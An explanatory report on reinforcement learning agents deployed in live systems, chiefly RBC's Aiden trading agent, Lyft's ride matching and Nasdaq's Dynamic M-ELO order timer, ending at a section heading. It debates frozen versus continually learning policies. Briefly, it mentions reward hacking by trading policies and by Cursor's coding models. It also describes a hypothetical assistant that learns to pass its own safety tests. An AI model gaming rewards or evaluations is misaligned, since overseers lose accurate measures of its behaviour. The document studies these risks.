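# Reinforcement learning agents in financial markets and other live systems: what has been deployed and what safety problems arise

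## What it means for an agent to learn while it acts on a live system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the best results. Its best-known successes were in games such as backgammon and Go, but companies now also use it to trade shares, match drivers with passengers, suggest code to programmers and run cooling plants. These are live systems, meaning real markets, products or plants rather than simulations or replays of past data. When a program learns on a live system, its mistakes affect real money, machines or people, whereas mistakes in a simulation do little harm. The danger depends on what the program controls and on whether anyone checks what it has learned before the program acts on it.

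### The learning loop

Researchers call the program an agent. At every step, the agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a number that the designers define and train the agent to maximize. The agent's policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. It is usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities. The agent learns by adjusting the network so that actions with good consequences become more probable.

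Suppose a pension fund asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares of a company within an hour. RBC Borealis, the AI research arm of the Royal Bank of Canada, explains how this task, known as order execution, fits the reinforcement learning loop. The agent observes the current offers in the market, the time left and the number of shares still to buy. It can buy some shares at once, post an offer and wait, or do nothing. The reward depends on how the price the agent paid compares with a benchmark, such as the average price of all trades in that hour. That average isn't known until the hour ends, so the reward comes late, and the agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions led to it.

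An action that looks cheap now can also make later purchases dearer. The agent therefore maximises the discounted sum of all the rewards ahead:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. A smaller γ gives distant rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a dollar saved a hundred steps from now counts for about 37 cents.

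### The order book and market impact

Most share trading runs through an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell a security at each price. An invented one might look like this:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $100.05 | 1,000 |
| Sell | $100.03 | 500 |
| Sell | $100.02 | 300 |
| Buy | $100.00 | 400 |
| Buy | $99.99 | 600 |

The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, here $100.00. The ask is the lowest price any seller will accept, here $100.02. The midpoint, $100.01, serves as the current price of the share.

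If the agent buys all 1,000 shares immediately, it gets 300 at $100.02, 500 at $100.03 and 200 at $100.05. It pays an average of $100.031 per share, or $21 more in total than at the midpoint. The purchase also uses up the two cheapest offers, which raises the ask to $100.05 and the midpoint by a cent and a half to $100.025. A price change caused by one's own trading is called market impact.

The agent could instead buy four lots of 250. If sellers refill the book at $100.02 after each lot, every lot costs $2.50 more than it would at the original midpoint. The total is $10, or $9.85 after discounting at γ = 0.99. But if news lifts the whole market by five cents after the first lot, the other three each cost $15 more than at the original midpoint, and the total before discounting is $47.50. *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* (Bacoyannis, Glukhov and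 colleagues, 2018), an account by a J.P. Morgan team, describes the same dilemma. Trading quickly moves the price, while trading slowly exposes the client to price moves unrelated to the order, so the agent has to learn when to trade slowly.

An agent cannot learn its full effect on a market from historical records. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) divides market impact into a direct part, which comes from using up standing offers, and an indirect part, which comes from other traders adjusting to what the agent does. A simulator built from past order books can reproduce the direct part but not the indirect part, because the traders in the record never saw the agent's orders. Many studies model only direct impact, or none. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution* adds simulated traders who react to the agent, though their reactions are only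 as realistic as the rules the researchers gave them. High-frequency trading is harder still, because fast markets respond to every event and outsiders can see them only in part. *Consistent time travel for realistic interactions with historical data* (2024) rates reinforcement learning as least effective in systems with both properties.

More detailed data do not remove the difficulty. A well-known 2006 execution study by Nevmyvaka and colleagues used a year and a half of Nasdaq order books recorded to the millisecond. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the study still tested its policies on historical data rather than in live trading.

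### Three arrangements that share the name "online"

Engineers who call an agent "online" may mean only that it is in service, or that it gets regular updates, or that it changes with every action it takes.

A frozen policy does not change while it acts in a live system. It learns beforehand from simulations, past records or human demonstrations, and its developers test it before release. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) want the field to move away from frozen policies, but they credit the approach with successes including the Go program AlphaGo and agents that controlled stratospheric balloons and the plasma in a fusion reactor.

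Under gated retraining, developers update the policy at intervals on recent data, much of it from the live system, and release the new version only if it passes a check. This may be a review by a person or committee, or an automatic trial against the version in service. Between releases the policy stays fixed. Earlier systems for matching drivers to passengers followed a similar schedule. They trained on a large store of past trips, ran unchanged for a period such as a week while new trips accumulated, and then trained again.

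Continuous learning drops both the interval and the test. The agent updates its policy while it acts, from the results of its latest actions, and the next action already uses the update. The ride-hailing company Lyft introduced such a system in 2021. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe it as the first documented ride-matching algorithm to learn in real time. It keeps an estimate V(s) of what a driver in situation s, meaning roughly a place and a time, will earn over the following hours. After each trip it corrects the estimate:

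V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the fare, d is the length of the trip, s′ is the driver's situation afterward, and α sets how far one trip can move the estimate. In an invented example, V(s) is $200, the fare is $30, the destination is worth $190 after discounting, and α is 0.1. The fare and destination together are worth $220, which is $20 more than expected, so the estimate rises by a tenth of that, to $202. The system makes new matches every few seconds, and nobody reviews the $2 increase before it affects them.

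Lyft did test the learning procedure as a whole. For a month it switched the algorithm on and off in blocks of hours everywhere it operated, and compared the results. With the algorithm on, requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, and the company estimated a gain of more than $30 million a year in revenue. Azagirre and colleagues admit that an algorithm which can change itself is hard to trust. They also decided against a deep neural network because they considered it too opaque for such a critical component, and instead built the estimate as a weighted sum of readable factors such as location and time of day. The evidence for Lyft's system is good, but it concerns a simple learner whose individual errors are small, because a poor match means a few minutes of waiting.

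### What exploration costs

An agent that always takes the action it currently estimates to be best may never learn that another is better. It has to explore, which means trying actions with uncertain results to learn from them. In a simulation, a bad trial only wastes some computing time.

Exploration in a market costs money. In an invented example, a broker's agent handles 10,000 orders a day, each worth $50,000. It explores on 5% of them, or 500 orders, and each of those does 2 basis points (0.02%) worse than usual. The loss is $10 per exploratory order and $5,000 a day, or about $1.25 million in a year of 250 trading days.

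The sum may be well spent. The other 9,500 orders are worth $475 million a day, so exploration pays for itself if it lowers their cost by slightly more than 0.1 basis points. But so small an improvement is hard to detect. If the cost of an order varies by chance with a standard deviation of 20 basis points, the agent needs about 160,000 exploratory orders to distinguish a gain of 0.1 basis points from luck with reasonable confidence. At 500 orders a day, that takes 320 trading days, and the market may have changed by then.

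*Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (2025) calls random exploration often unsuitable in finance and notes that extreme price moves are more frequent there than a normal distribution predicts, so a few trials can lose far more than the average. *Financial Trading as a Game* (2018) had already ruled out random exploration because of transaction costs. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists fees, slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price obtained) and operational errors among the costs of training in the market, but still names such training as one way around a simulator's flaws, because the real market includes the reactions that historical records lack.

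Freezing the policy ends the losses caused by exploration. Gated retraining may not end them, because recent data provide information only about actions the policy tried, so the policy may still have to explore between updates.

### Changing and adversarial environments

A non-stationary environment is one whose rules or statistics change over time. Behdin and colleagues distinguish four causes. The agent's own actions can change the environment, as when a market responds to an automated strategy. Outside forces such as seasons, ageing hardware or new regulation can also change it. The designers can change the goal. Finally, the agent can meet situations that were absent from its training, including rare disasters that it has wrongly learned to treat as impossible. Lyft's estimates show that a learner can adapt to some of these changes without anyone retraining it. In Miami, the estimated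 value of an available driver rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when demand went up and drivers were scarce, and returned to about that level towards the end of the week.

Markets are adversarial environments, in which many participants can gain by making the agent do badly. A trader who recognises that a large buyer is at work can buy first and sell to that buyer at a higher price. According to Bacoyannis and colleagues, this is why execution agents try to place orders that resemble everyone else's in size and price. If an agent keeps learning after release, opponents can also try to influence what it learns. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish this deliberate steering from the drift that ordinary, well-meant use can cause. Opponents can't steer a frozen policy in this way, though they can exploit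 its existing habits for as long as it stays in service.

Designers can also cause the trouble when their setup allows reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward in a way they did not want. *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that trading policies can exploit flaws in the program that replays past prices and then fail badly on new data. Reward hacking has also occurred in a live product, with Cursor's coding models.

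### The case for learning after release

The most general argument for continued learning comes from Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their 2024 big world hypothesis, which holds that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Such an agent is too small to represent the best policy. Javed made a stronger claim in an earlier talk abstract, published by Amii (2023), a machine-learning institute in Alberta, where he said that even unlimited data would not overcome this limit. The agent can only hold an approximation that suits its present circumstances, and must revise it as those circumstances change.

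Javed and Sutton think bigger computers do not solve this, because the world grows more complex along with them. A market, for example, consists largely of other participants' computers, which also get bigger. The two have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that simulators are also too small for the world they imitate.

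*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the idea a mathematical form. It treats the agent as a small computation running inside a larger one, its environment, so the agent is always smaller, however much capacity it has. In this setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. But this result depends on the goal the paper sets, called interactivity, which is behaviour that keeps getting more complex while remaining predictable from past experience. An agent with that goal obviously should not stop learning. The proof does not cover agents with other goals, such as buying shares cheaply. In the paper's experiments, standard deep networks struggled to keep adapting.

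*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "Platonic representation" hypothesis, which holds that larger models trained on more tasks converge on the same picture of reality. If that is right, an agent trained in a good enough simulation could work in the real world straight away.

Behdin and colleagues use the big world argument to advise companies. They argue that when an environment is too complex to master in advance and the system still receives a trustworthy reward after release, a company that ignores the reward gives up performance. A frozen policy in such an environment gets worse until someone notices and retrains it, then gets worse again. Some problems need no further learning. For example, a checkers program that has solved the game cannot improve.

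### The case for freezing the policy

The argument against letting an agent learn in service is that a test covers only the policy as it was when tested. A frozen policy doesn't change after testing, so the results still apply to it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users. Many users who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, with no attacker involved. After six months, the test results no longer describe the assistant in use. Bad lessons are also hard to remove, because they are stored in the network's weights and nobody can reliably cut them out. Repeated testing helps, but the assistant may also learn from the tests and become good at passing them. For trading, Bacoyannis and colleagues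 note that some regions legally require algorithms to behave in predictable, controllable and explainable ways.

Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy is not a safe alternative, because conditions change from those it was tested under. The policy then degrades or people have to intervene, and both carry risks. This is a fair objection to freezing a policy permanently, but a much weaker one to gated retraining, which also adapts to new conditions, only later. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a form of learning and object mainly that people decide when and how it happens, but that human control is its main advantage for safety.

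Updates can make an agent worse. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) took two programs that plan a car's path, updated them in stages on recorded human driving, as a manufacturer might after release, and had the old and new versions drive in simulation. In 24 series of updates, no method produced a measurable improvement on the original. In one series, the original had passed 48 of 56 scenarios; the final version failed 28 of those 48 and passed only 2 that the original had failed. For one program, half of the 12 final versions looked better than the original when the researchers only compared planned paths with recorded ones, but all 12 scored worse when they drove in simulation. The programs learned by imitating drivers and not from rewards, so the figures do not carry over directly to trading agents, but the finding that tests on old data alone can miss a harmful update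 probably does.

Whether it is practical to test every update before using it depends on how much the agent does. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider a full test after every update impossible for general-purpose systems that learn separately from each user. They propose forecasting how such systems will change, and using monitors to pause or reverse the learning when the forecasts fail. They think full tests after each step are feasible for an agent with a few well-defined tasks, such as one that only buys shares. The main drawback for that agent's owner is delay, because the old version keeps trading for hours or days in a market that has changed.

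## RBC's Aiden, a share-trading agent trained in simulation

Aiden is a program that buys and sells shares for clients of RBC Capital Markets, the investment banking arm of the Royal Bank of Canada. The bank launched it in October 2020 for US and Canadian shares (RBC Capital Markets, 2020), and later offered it in the UK and the rest of Europe. The launch followed five years of experiments with deep learning, according to WatersTechnology's *Inside RBC's Aiden project* (2021). The client decides which share to trade, how much of it, and whether to buy or sell. Unlike agents that choose their own trades, Aiden only carries out the order, so it can't choose the wrong company to invest in. It can still cost clients money by trading at poor prices.

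### The order and its benchmark

Brokers call the client's whole order the parent order, and the pieces they cut it into child orders. The benchmark for Aiden's first algorithm is the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the average price of all trades in the share over the period, with larger trades counting for more:

VWAP = Σ(price × shares) ÷ Σ(shares)

RBC bases Aiden's reward on the difference between the agent's average price and the market's volume-weighted average price (VWAP). Suppose that 40,000 shares trade at $50.00, 50,000 at $50.10 and 10,000 at $50.40 during one hour. Buyers have paid $5,009,000 for 100,000 shares, so the VWAP is $50.09. An agent that bought 1,000 of those shares at an average of $50.07 beat the VWAP by 2 cents a share, or $20 in total. An agent that paid an average of $50.12 missed it by 3 cents a share.

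The VWAP is a flawed target because it includes the agent's own trades. If the agent's buying pushes the price up, the VWAP rises too, which hides part of the extra cost. An agent that did all the buying in the hour would match the VWAP exactly, however much it overpaid.

The arrival price, the price when the order reached the broker, doesn't have this flaw. If the share in the example was at $50.00 at the start, the agent that paid $50.07 beat the VWAP but paid 7 cents more than the arrival price. But an agent's result against the arrival price also includes the effect of price moves it did not cause. In 2022 RBC Capital Markets added a second algorithm, Aiden Arrival, which targets the arrival price.

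### What the agent observes and controls

At each step Aiden receives several hundred numbers. Some describe the market, such as recent price changes or an imbalance between supply and demand. Others describe the agent itself, such as how aggressively it has traded lately and how many shares it has left to trade. RBC Borealis rescales the market numbers so that cheap and expensive shares produce similar inputs, which lets one policy trade many different shares. *Reinforcement Learning*, a set of slides by Taylor, a former researcher at RBC's AI lab, describes the exact inputs as core trade secrets that RBC kept out of its patent filings. Even the researchers knew only some of them.

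Aiden chooses among levels of aggressiveness. At the most aggressive, it buys immediately at the ask. At the least aggressive, it does nothing or withdraws offers it has already posted. A separate program converts the chosen level into orders, so the agent never sets a price or quantity itself. Hilton, the bank's European head of multi-asset agency solutions, writes in *RBC's Aiden VWAP* that Aiden has discretion "within guardrails", but does not specify them. Such limits matter because, as Taylor points out, learning to maximize average reward does not teach an agent what it must never do. Taylor suggests a filter that blocks forbidden actions as one remedy.

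The neural network that chooses the level has an actor, which is the policy that gives each level a probability, and a critic, which predicts the total reward still to come. The network is also recurrent, passing a list of numbers from each step to the next as a kind of memory. A single view of the order book shows standing offers but not what traders intend to do next, and the memory lets the agent use what it has observed over the past few minutes.

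### How the policy learns

After a batch of simulated orders, the training program subtracts the critic's prediction for each decision from the reward that followed. The difference, Ψ (psi), measures how much better or worse the agent did than predicted. If the critic predicted a gain of 1 cent a share over the VWAP and the agent gained 3 cents, Ψ is +2, and the program makes that action more probable in similar situations. If Ψ is negative, it makes the action less probable. Without the subtraction, the program would also reinforce actions that were followed by good results only because the market was easy.

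Much of Ψ is luck, because prices move for reasons unrelated to the agent. A few lucky orders could therefore change the policy drastically. RBC guards against this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training method that removes the benefit of large changes. It starts from the ratio

f = new probability of the action ÷ old probability of the action

Simpler training would maximize f × Ψ, which always rewards a further increase in the probability of a successful action. PPO instead maximizes

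min(f, 1 + ε) × Ψ if Ψ is positive

max(f, 1 − ε) × Ψ if Ψ is negative

where ε (epsilon) is a small number that the designers choose. Suppose ε is 0.2, Ψ is +2, and the old policy gave the action a probability of 0.30. At a new probability of 0.36, f is 1.2 and the objective is 2.4. At 0.60, f would be 2, but the formula still counts it as 1.2, so the objective stays at 2.4 and the program has no reason to go beyond 0.36. With a Ψ of −2, it would have no reason to go below 0.24.

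The clipping makes training steadier, but it limits only the size of each update. After each update, the agent trades a new batch of simulated orders, and the next update starts from the new probabilities. Six successful rounds in a row could therefore raise the action's probability from 0.30 to about 0.90. Clipping protects against a short run of luck, but not against a lasting error, such as a simulator that makes a bad habit look profitable every time.

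PPO also needs on-policy data, meaning data produced by the current version of the policy. Records of other traders' orders don't qualify, and the agent's own orders soon become too old to use, so RBC needs a steady supply of new practice orders.

### Simulated markets and real ones

RBC Borealis says it trains Aiden in a simulator because the agent needs more experience than it could gather in years of real trading, and because RBC can't let it trade clients' orders before it has learned to trade well. To show how much experience an agent can need, Taylor cites OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 by playing the equivalent of 180 years of it every day. Aiden's simulator uses past trading data and runs much faster than a real market. RBC can also put several learning agents into the same simulated market, where they compete and learn from one another.

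A simulator built from past data still misses indirect impact, which is how other traders react to the agent's orders. The first large study of reinforcement learning for order execution, *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution* (Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns, 2006), had this problem. It trained agents to trade 5,000 or 10,000 shares of Amazon, Nvidia or Qualcomm within two or eight minutes. The baseline was a simple strategy that posts the whole order at one well-chosen price, then trades whatever is left at the end at the best prices available. Agents that knew only the time and the number of shares left had trading costs 27% to 36% lower than this baseline. Adding information about the market, such as the gap between bid and ask, raised the saving to 50% or more.

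During training, the order book moved on as if the agent had never traded. In the tests, Nevmyvaka and colleagues kept the effects of the agent's orders in the book, and they took the good results as evidence that leaving those effects out of training was roughly sound. The results show that an agent can do well even if its training ignores its direct effect on the book. But the tests, like the training, used past orders from traders who could not react to the agent, so they can't show that such reactions are unimportant.

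*Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) defends the use of replay when the agent's orders are too small to change what others do. That defence is weaker for a broker, because other traders can notice a hundred purchases in a row even if each child order is small. Researchers still use replay, including in *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026), which acknowledges that its simulated market leaves out other participants' reactions.

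Studies of real markets give an idea of what replay omits. They find that the price change caused by a large order follows roughly a square-root law:

I = σ × Y × √(Q ÷ V)

Here I is the price change, σ (sigma) is the share's daily volatility, Q is the size of the order, V is the day's trading volume, and Y is a constant of about 0.5. For a share with a daily volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.1%, or 5 cents on a $50 share. An order four times as large moves it twice as far. After the order ends, the price change shrinks to about two-thirds of its peak within one or two times the order's duration, and to about half within ten times the duration.

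In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulators reproduce this behaviour. They inserted orders made up of 100 small trades into simulated markets for five US shares. Plain replay produced no measurable lasting impact. Five neural networks that generate new market messages one after another, as a language model generates words, reacted too strongly. For the chipmaker AMD, the impact was 4 to 17 times what the square-root law predicts for a real order of that size. The impact also grew too steeply with order size, and none of the five models showed a credible recovery afterward on any of the five shares.

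An agent could learn the wrong pace from either kind of market. Replay leaves out part of the cost of buying steadily. If the impact never fades, an agent gains nothing by pausing between purchases, whereas in a real market new offers arrive and the price partly recovers. Nigmatulin and colleagues conclude that today's neural simulators are unsuitable for training execution agents. They used data from one month and one exchange, and every order they inserted made up about a tenth of trading, so the size of the errors may differ elsewhere. They also found that the model with the most realistic-looking output can reproduce impact less accurately than its rivals, so a simulator that passes the usual realism tests may still mislead an agent. *TradeFM* (2026), for example, cites as evidence of realism that its simulated price falls when sell orders are inserted and rises when buy orders are, but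 the five failed models also get the direction right.

Other researchers write the reactions into the simulator themselves. In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) keep a running total of recent purchases minus sales, in which older trades gradually count for less, and let it influence later activity in the simulated market. This reproduces the way a large order's price impact flattens out and then partly reverses. An older approach fills the simulated market with traders that follow fixed rules. Karpe and Fang (2020) trained an execution agent this way in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation*. In some scenarios, the agent ended up close to the simplest schedule, trading equal amounts at equal intervals. That schedule may have been the best available, or the simulated traders may have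 lacked exploitable patterns that real traders have.

RBC Borealis does not explain in its technical article how the rest of Aiden's simulated market responds to an order. The competing agents provide some reaction, but they are themselves learning programs that RBC built. Bacoyannis and colleagues at J.P. Morgan faced the same difficulty, and wrote in 2018 that their simulator, which aimed to imitate the market's response to their agent, could not yet reproduce every property of a real market.

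### Whether Aiden keeps learning after release

RBC's publicity gives the impression that Aiden learns continuously. In the launch announcement, the bank said the platform could "learn from each of its previous actions". Two years later it described Aiden Arrival as using reinforcement learning to "gain experience in real-time". Hilton writes that the agent learns "both during and after the trade", and RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* describes it as learning from its experiences in the market. The technical article, by contrast, describes training in a simulator and does not mention updates after release.

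These accounts may be compatible. A frozen policy can adapt during an order because its inputs include the latest prices and its own recent actions, and because the recurrent network carries memory from step to step. If the market suddenly becomes volatile, the agent behaves differently although nobody has changed the network. Marketing staff could reasonably call this real-time adaptation. This would also explain why RBC stresses that Aiden doesn't need constant reprogramming. In *RBC to Expand AI-Based Trading Platform* (Basar, 2021), Shary Mudassir, then a co-head of electronic trading at the bank, said that changing the code of older algorithms could take weeks or months.

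Aiden is unlikely to learn much during a trade, in the strict sense of changing its network, because the main reward arrives only at the end. It is more plausible that RBC could use the results of finished orders to train the next version. That would be gated retraining if someone tested the new version first, and continuous learning otherwise. RBC gives no retraining schedule or release test in any of these accounts, whereas Nasdaq has said publicly that it retrains its order timer every week.

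The distinction also affects what clients pay for. Hilton writes that Aiden "proactively explores new trading patterns within defined parameters". If the bank uses the results to improve the policy, current clients pay for experiments that benefit later ones. A frozen policy would not learn from its random choices, so RBC would need another reason to keep them, such as making its orders harder for other traders to predict.

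### Live results and other banks' agents

Good live results would matter more than any flaw in the simulator, but RBC has released little about them. At the launch, it said that the VWAP algorithm had significantly reduced slippage in US shares under a standardized evaluation meant to eliminate bias, but it gave no figures and did not name the algorithm it had compared Aiden with. Mudassir told Basar that Aiden had continued to perform strongly in tests during the market turmoil of March 2020 and that clients' feedback had been "stellar". By comparison, Lyft published both the design and the results of its month-long trial. RBC's claims may well be true, but outsiders can't tell whether Aiden saves clients 0.01% or 0.001%.

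In 2021 RBC planned a portal, Aiden Insights, where clients could see explanations of Aiden's actions in real time. Hilton later described an initial version that RBC staff use to explain the trades to clients.

J.P. Morgan had introduced a similar agent, LOXM, earlier. The bank reportedly began using it in Europe in early 2017 and worldwide at the end of that year, according to *Exploring data with AI* (2018), an article from the futures industry's trade association, FIA. LOXM decided how many shares to offer or bid for, at what price and for how long. Vaslav Glukhov, who led the bank's electronic trading research for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said at a conference covered by Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM* (2018) that the team simulated orders and their market impact and fed the resulting rewards back to the agent. Glukhov also said that the bank had to be able to show regulators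 that its algorithms would not disrupt markets, and that it was moving very cautiously because the prospects for deep learning in electronic trading were not yet clear.

By November 2018, Bacoyannis and colleagues were running the second generation of an order-placement agent at the bank. They trained separate policies for small tasks, such as placing an aggressive order or a patient one, and then a higher-level policy to combine them. Splitting up the decisions this way made the agent's behaviour easier to understand.

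In 2019 another part of J.P. Morgan launched a deep neural network for executing currency trades and said the network would replicate reinforcement learning. *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* reports that the bank later withdrew the model because of its complexity and difficulties in interpreting the data, and turned to simpler models that it could explain more easily to clients. RBC meanwhile planned to extend Aiden's technology to currencies and interest rates, according to *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*.

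It is hard to tell how widely banks use such agents today. FIA found in 2018 that few banks would reveal details of their machine learning projects, especially in trading. An undated page on RBC's website lists Aiden as a trading platform that uses deep reinforcement learning. By October, RBC (2026) was also using the name for an AI platform that all 8,000 of its Capital Markets employees can use, with tools that draft research reports and prepare client presentations. RBC's announcement of that platform contains nothing about trading. In November, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* that traders expect to keep their jobs for some time, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. Those traders were discussing programs that might replace them, which would do much more than carry out an order whose size and direction a client has already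 fixed.

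## Nasdaq's order timer, retrained every week under rules approved by the SEC

The US stock exchange Nasdaq uses a reinforcement learning agent to set how long orders of one type, called Dynamic M-ELO, must wait before they can trade. RBC could launch Aiden without publishing how it works, but a US exchange must file changes to its trading rules with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Nasdaq applied in December 2022, amended the application twice and received approval in September 2023. Nasdaq (2023) calls Dynamic M-ELO the first AI-powered order type from an exchange to win SEC approval. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023) contains Nasdaq's description of the agent and the regulator's reasons for allowing it. *Applying Artificial Intelligence & Reinforcement Learning Methods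 Towards Improving Execution Outcomes*, a white paper by Kafkes, Puig Ruiz and colleagues (2022) attached to the order, explains how they built the agent at Nasdaq.

### Why the orders wait

A Midpoint Extended Life Order (M-ELO) is a hidden order to buy or sell at the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest ask on all US exchanges. It suits pension funds and other long-term investors, who can wait briefly but don't want to trade just before the price moves against them. Suppose a fund has an ordinary order to buy at a midpoint of $50.01. A fast trader notices that the price is about to drop, sells to the fund at $50.01 and buys the shares back at $49.98 a few milliseconds later. An M-ELO makes this hard because it trades only after a wait, and only with other orders that have also waited. By the time the fast trader's order can trade, the midpoint has probably fallen.

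When Nasdaq introduced the order in 2018, the wait was half a second. Some users avoided it for shares that usually traded faster than that, and in 2020 Nasdaq cut the wait to 10 milliseconds. Users later told the exchange that even 10 milliseconds was sometimes longer than they needed.

Nasdaq judges the wait by two measures. The fill rate is the proportion of submitted shares that trade. If investors submit orders for 10,000 shares and 4,000 of those trade, the fill rate is 40%. The mark-out is the price move after a trade:

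mark-out = 10,000 × |P₀ − P₁| ÷ P₁

Here P₀ is the midpoint at the time of the trade, P₁ is the midpoint one second later, and the result is in basis points. If the midpoint moves from $50.00 to $50.01, the mark-out is 2 basis points. The formula measures only the size of the move, because a rise that benefits the buyer costs the seller the same amount.

A longer wait gives the price time to settle, which should lower the mark-out, but it also gives traders on the other side time to withdraw their orders. Brokers' programs keep moving orders between exchanges in search of a match, so two compatible orders can miss each other by a few milliseconds. Any fixed wait is a compromise between calm and turbulent markets, so Nasdaq wanted an agent that would shorten the wait when prices were steady and lengthen it when they became unsteady.

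### What the agent observes and decides

The agent makes a decision for each stock every 30 seconds, or 780 times in a trading day. It observes 142 numbers drawn from public price data and M-ELO activity, then shortens or lengthens the wait by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds, or leaves it unchanged. In normal conditions the wait must stay between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds, which allows ten settings in steps of 0.25. The wait for every stock starts the day at 1.25 milliseconds.

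According to the SEC's order, the agent tends to lengthen the wait when the best bid and ask fluctuate more, when the gap between them widens, or when more participants place M-ELOs to sell. It tends to shorten the wait when trades are larger or when there are more unfilled M-ELOs to buy.

Nasdaq's engineers thought the ideal agent would choose a new wait for every incoming order, but such an agent would have been too hard to build because the exchange's machines work in billionths of a second. They considered an interval of 15 to 30 seconds practical, and chose 30 to give the agent more time to learn between actions. The agent therefore adjusts the wait slowly. It needs at least three decisions, spread over at least a minute, to go from 1.25 to 2.5 milliseconds.

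A change to the wait applies to orders already waiting as well as new ones. If an order has waited 1 millisecond out of 2 when the agent lowers the wait to 1.5, it has 0.5 milliseconds left. This prevents a later order with a shorter wait from overtaking it.

### Training in a simulated order book

Nasdaq trained the agent in a simulation. The reward compares the agent's results with those of the old 10-millisecond wait on the same orders:

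reward = λ × (M₁₀ − M) + (1 − λ) × (F − F₁₀)

M and F are the agent's mark-out and fill rate, M₁₀ and F₁₀ are the same measures under the old wait, and λ (lambda) sets how much the mark-out counts relative to the fill rate. In an invented example with λ at 0.5, the agent lowers the mark-out from 1.0 to 0.8 basis points and raises the fill rate from 0.40 to 0.46. The reward is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.06, or 0.13. If a very short wait raised the fill rate to 0.50 and the mark-out to 1.1, the reward would be zero. Kafkes and colleagues print the mark-out difference with the opposite sign, which would reward large price moves. This is presumably a mistake, since the trained agent reduced mark-outs.

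Aiden's network gives each action a probability. Nasdaq's network, which has more than 35,000 parameters, instead estimates a Q-value for each of the five actions, meaning the total discounted reward that would follow from it. Nasdaq used a training method called a double deep Q-network. The program stores each experience as a situation, an action, a reward r and the next situation s′. In the standard form of the method, it then computes a target for the Q-value of that action:

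target = r + γ × Q′(s′, a*)

Here a* is the action that the main network rates highest in the next situation, and Q′ is the value that a second, slower-changing copy of the network gives that action. If r is 0.13, γ is 0.5 and Q′ is 0.20, the target is 0.23. The main network then moves its estimate toward the target, much as Lyft's system does. Some estimates are too high by chance, and a single network that both picked and scored the best action would favour those estimates and then train on them. Using a second copy to score the action reduces this problem. The method can also learn from experience gathered by older versions of the policy, which PPO, the method RBC uses, can't.

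The training data came from the first quarter of 2022 and covered 380 of the 6,257 shares that traded through M-ELOs. Those 380 accounted for about 67% of M-ELO volume. With 780 decisions per share per day, the agent could train on roughly 18 million decisions.

The simulator matches past orders as the exchange would have matched them under a different wait. But traders also cancel at different times when the wait changes, and the records only cover cancellations made under a 10-millisecond wait. Kafkes and colleagues therefore used a statistical model of cancellations. If a user typically cancelled 30% of its orders in a share at a certain time of day, the simulator gives each such order a 30% chance of being cancelled, at a random time.

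To check the simulator, they ran it with a 10-millisecond wait and compared the simulated trades with the real ones. It produced slightly too few trades but otherwise matched well, scoring above 0.95 on average. (They call the score a root-mean-square error, but a high error would be bad, so they probably mean a correlation.) However, the agent never chooses 10 milliseconds, and Nasdaq had no real data for waits of 0.25 to 2.5 milliseconds, so nobody could test the simulator at the settings the agent uses. The simulator also replays past incoming orders, so it misses any new ones that a shorter wait might attract.

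### The simulated results

In the simulation, the agent raised the fill rate by 20.3% and lowered mark-outs by 11.4% compared with the fixed wait. These are relative changes, so a fill rate of 40% would rise to about 48%. Nasdaq added the two figures together and reported a combined improvement of 31.7%, but the sum is meaningless because the percentages measure changes in different quantities. In its announcement, Nasdaq mentioned an improvement of over 30% "in testing", then wrote that the order type "has shown" the 20.3% and 11.4% gains, although no investor had used it yet.

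When Nasdaq set the wait at random in its tests, the fill rate rose by roughly 22%, slightly more than with the trained agent. Most or all of the gain in fill rate therefore seems to come from a shorter wait, which needs no AI. Any benefit from the agent's choices would have to come from keeping mark-outs low while raising the fill rate.

### The instability detector and the 12-millisecond fallback

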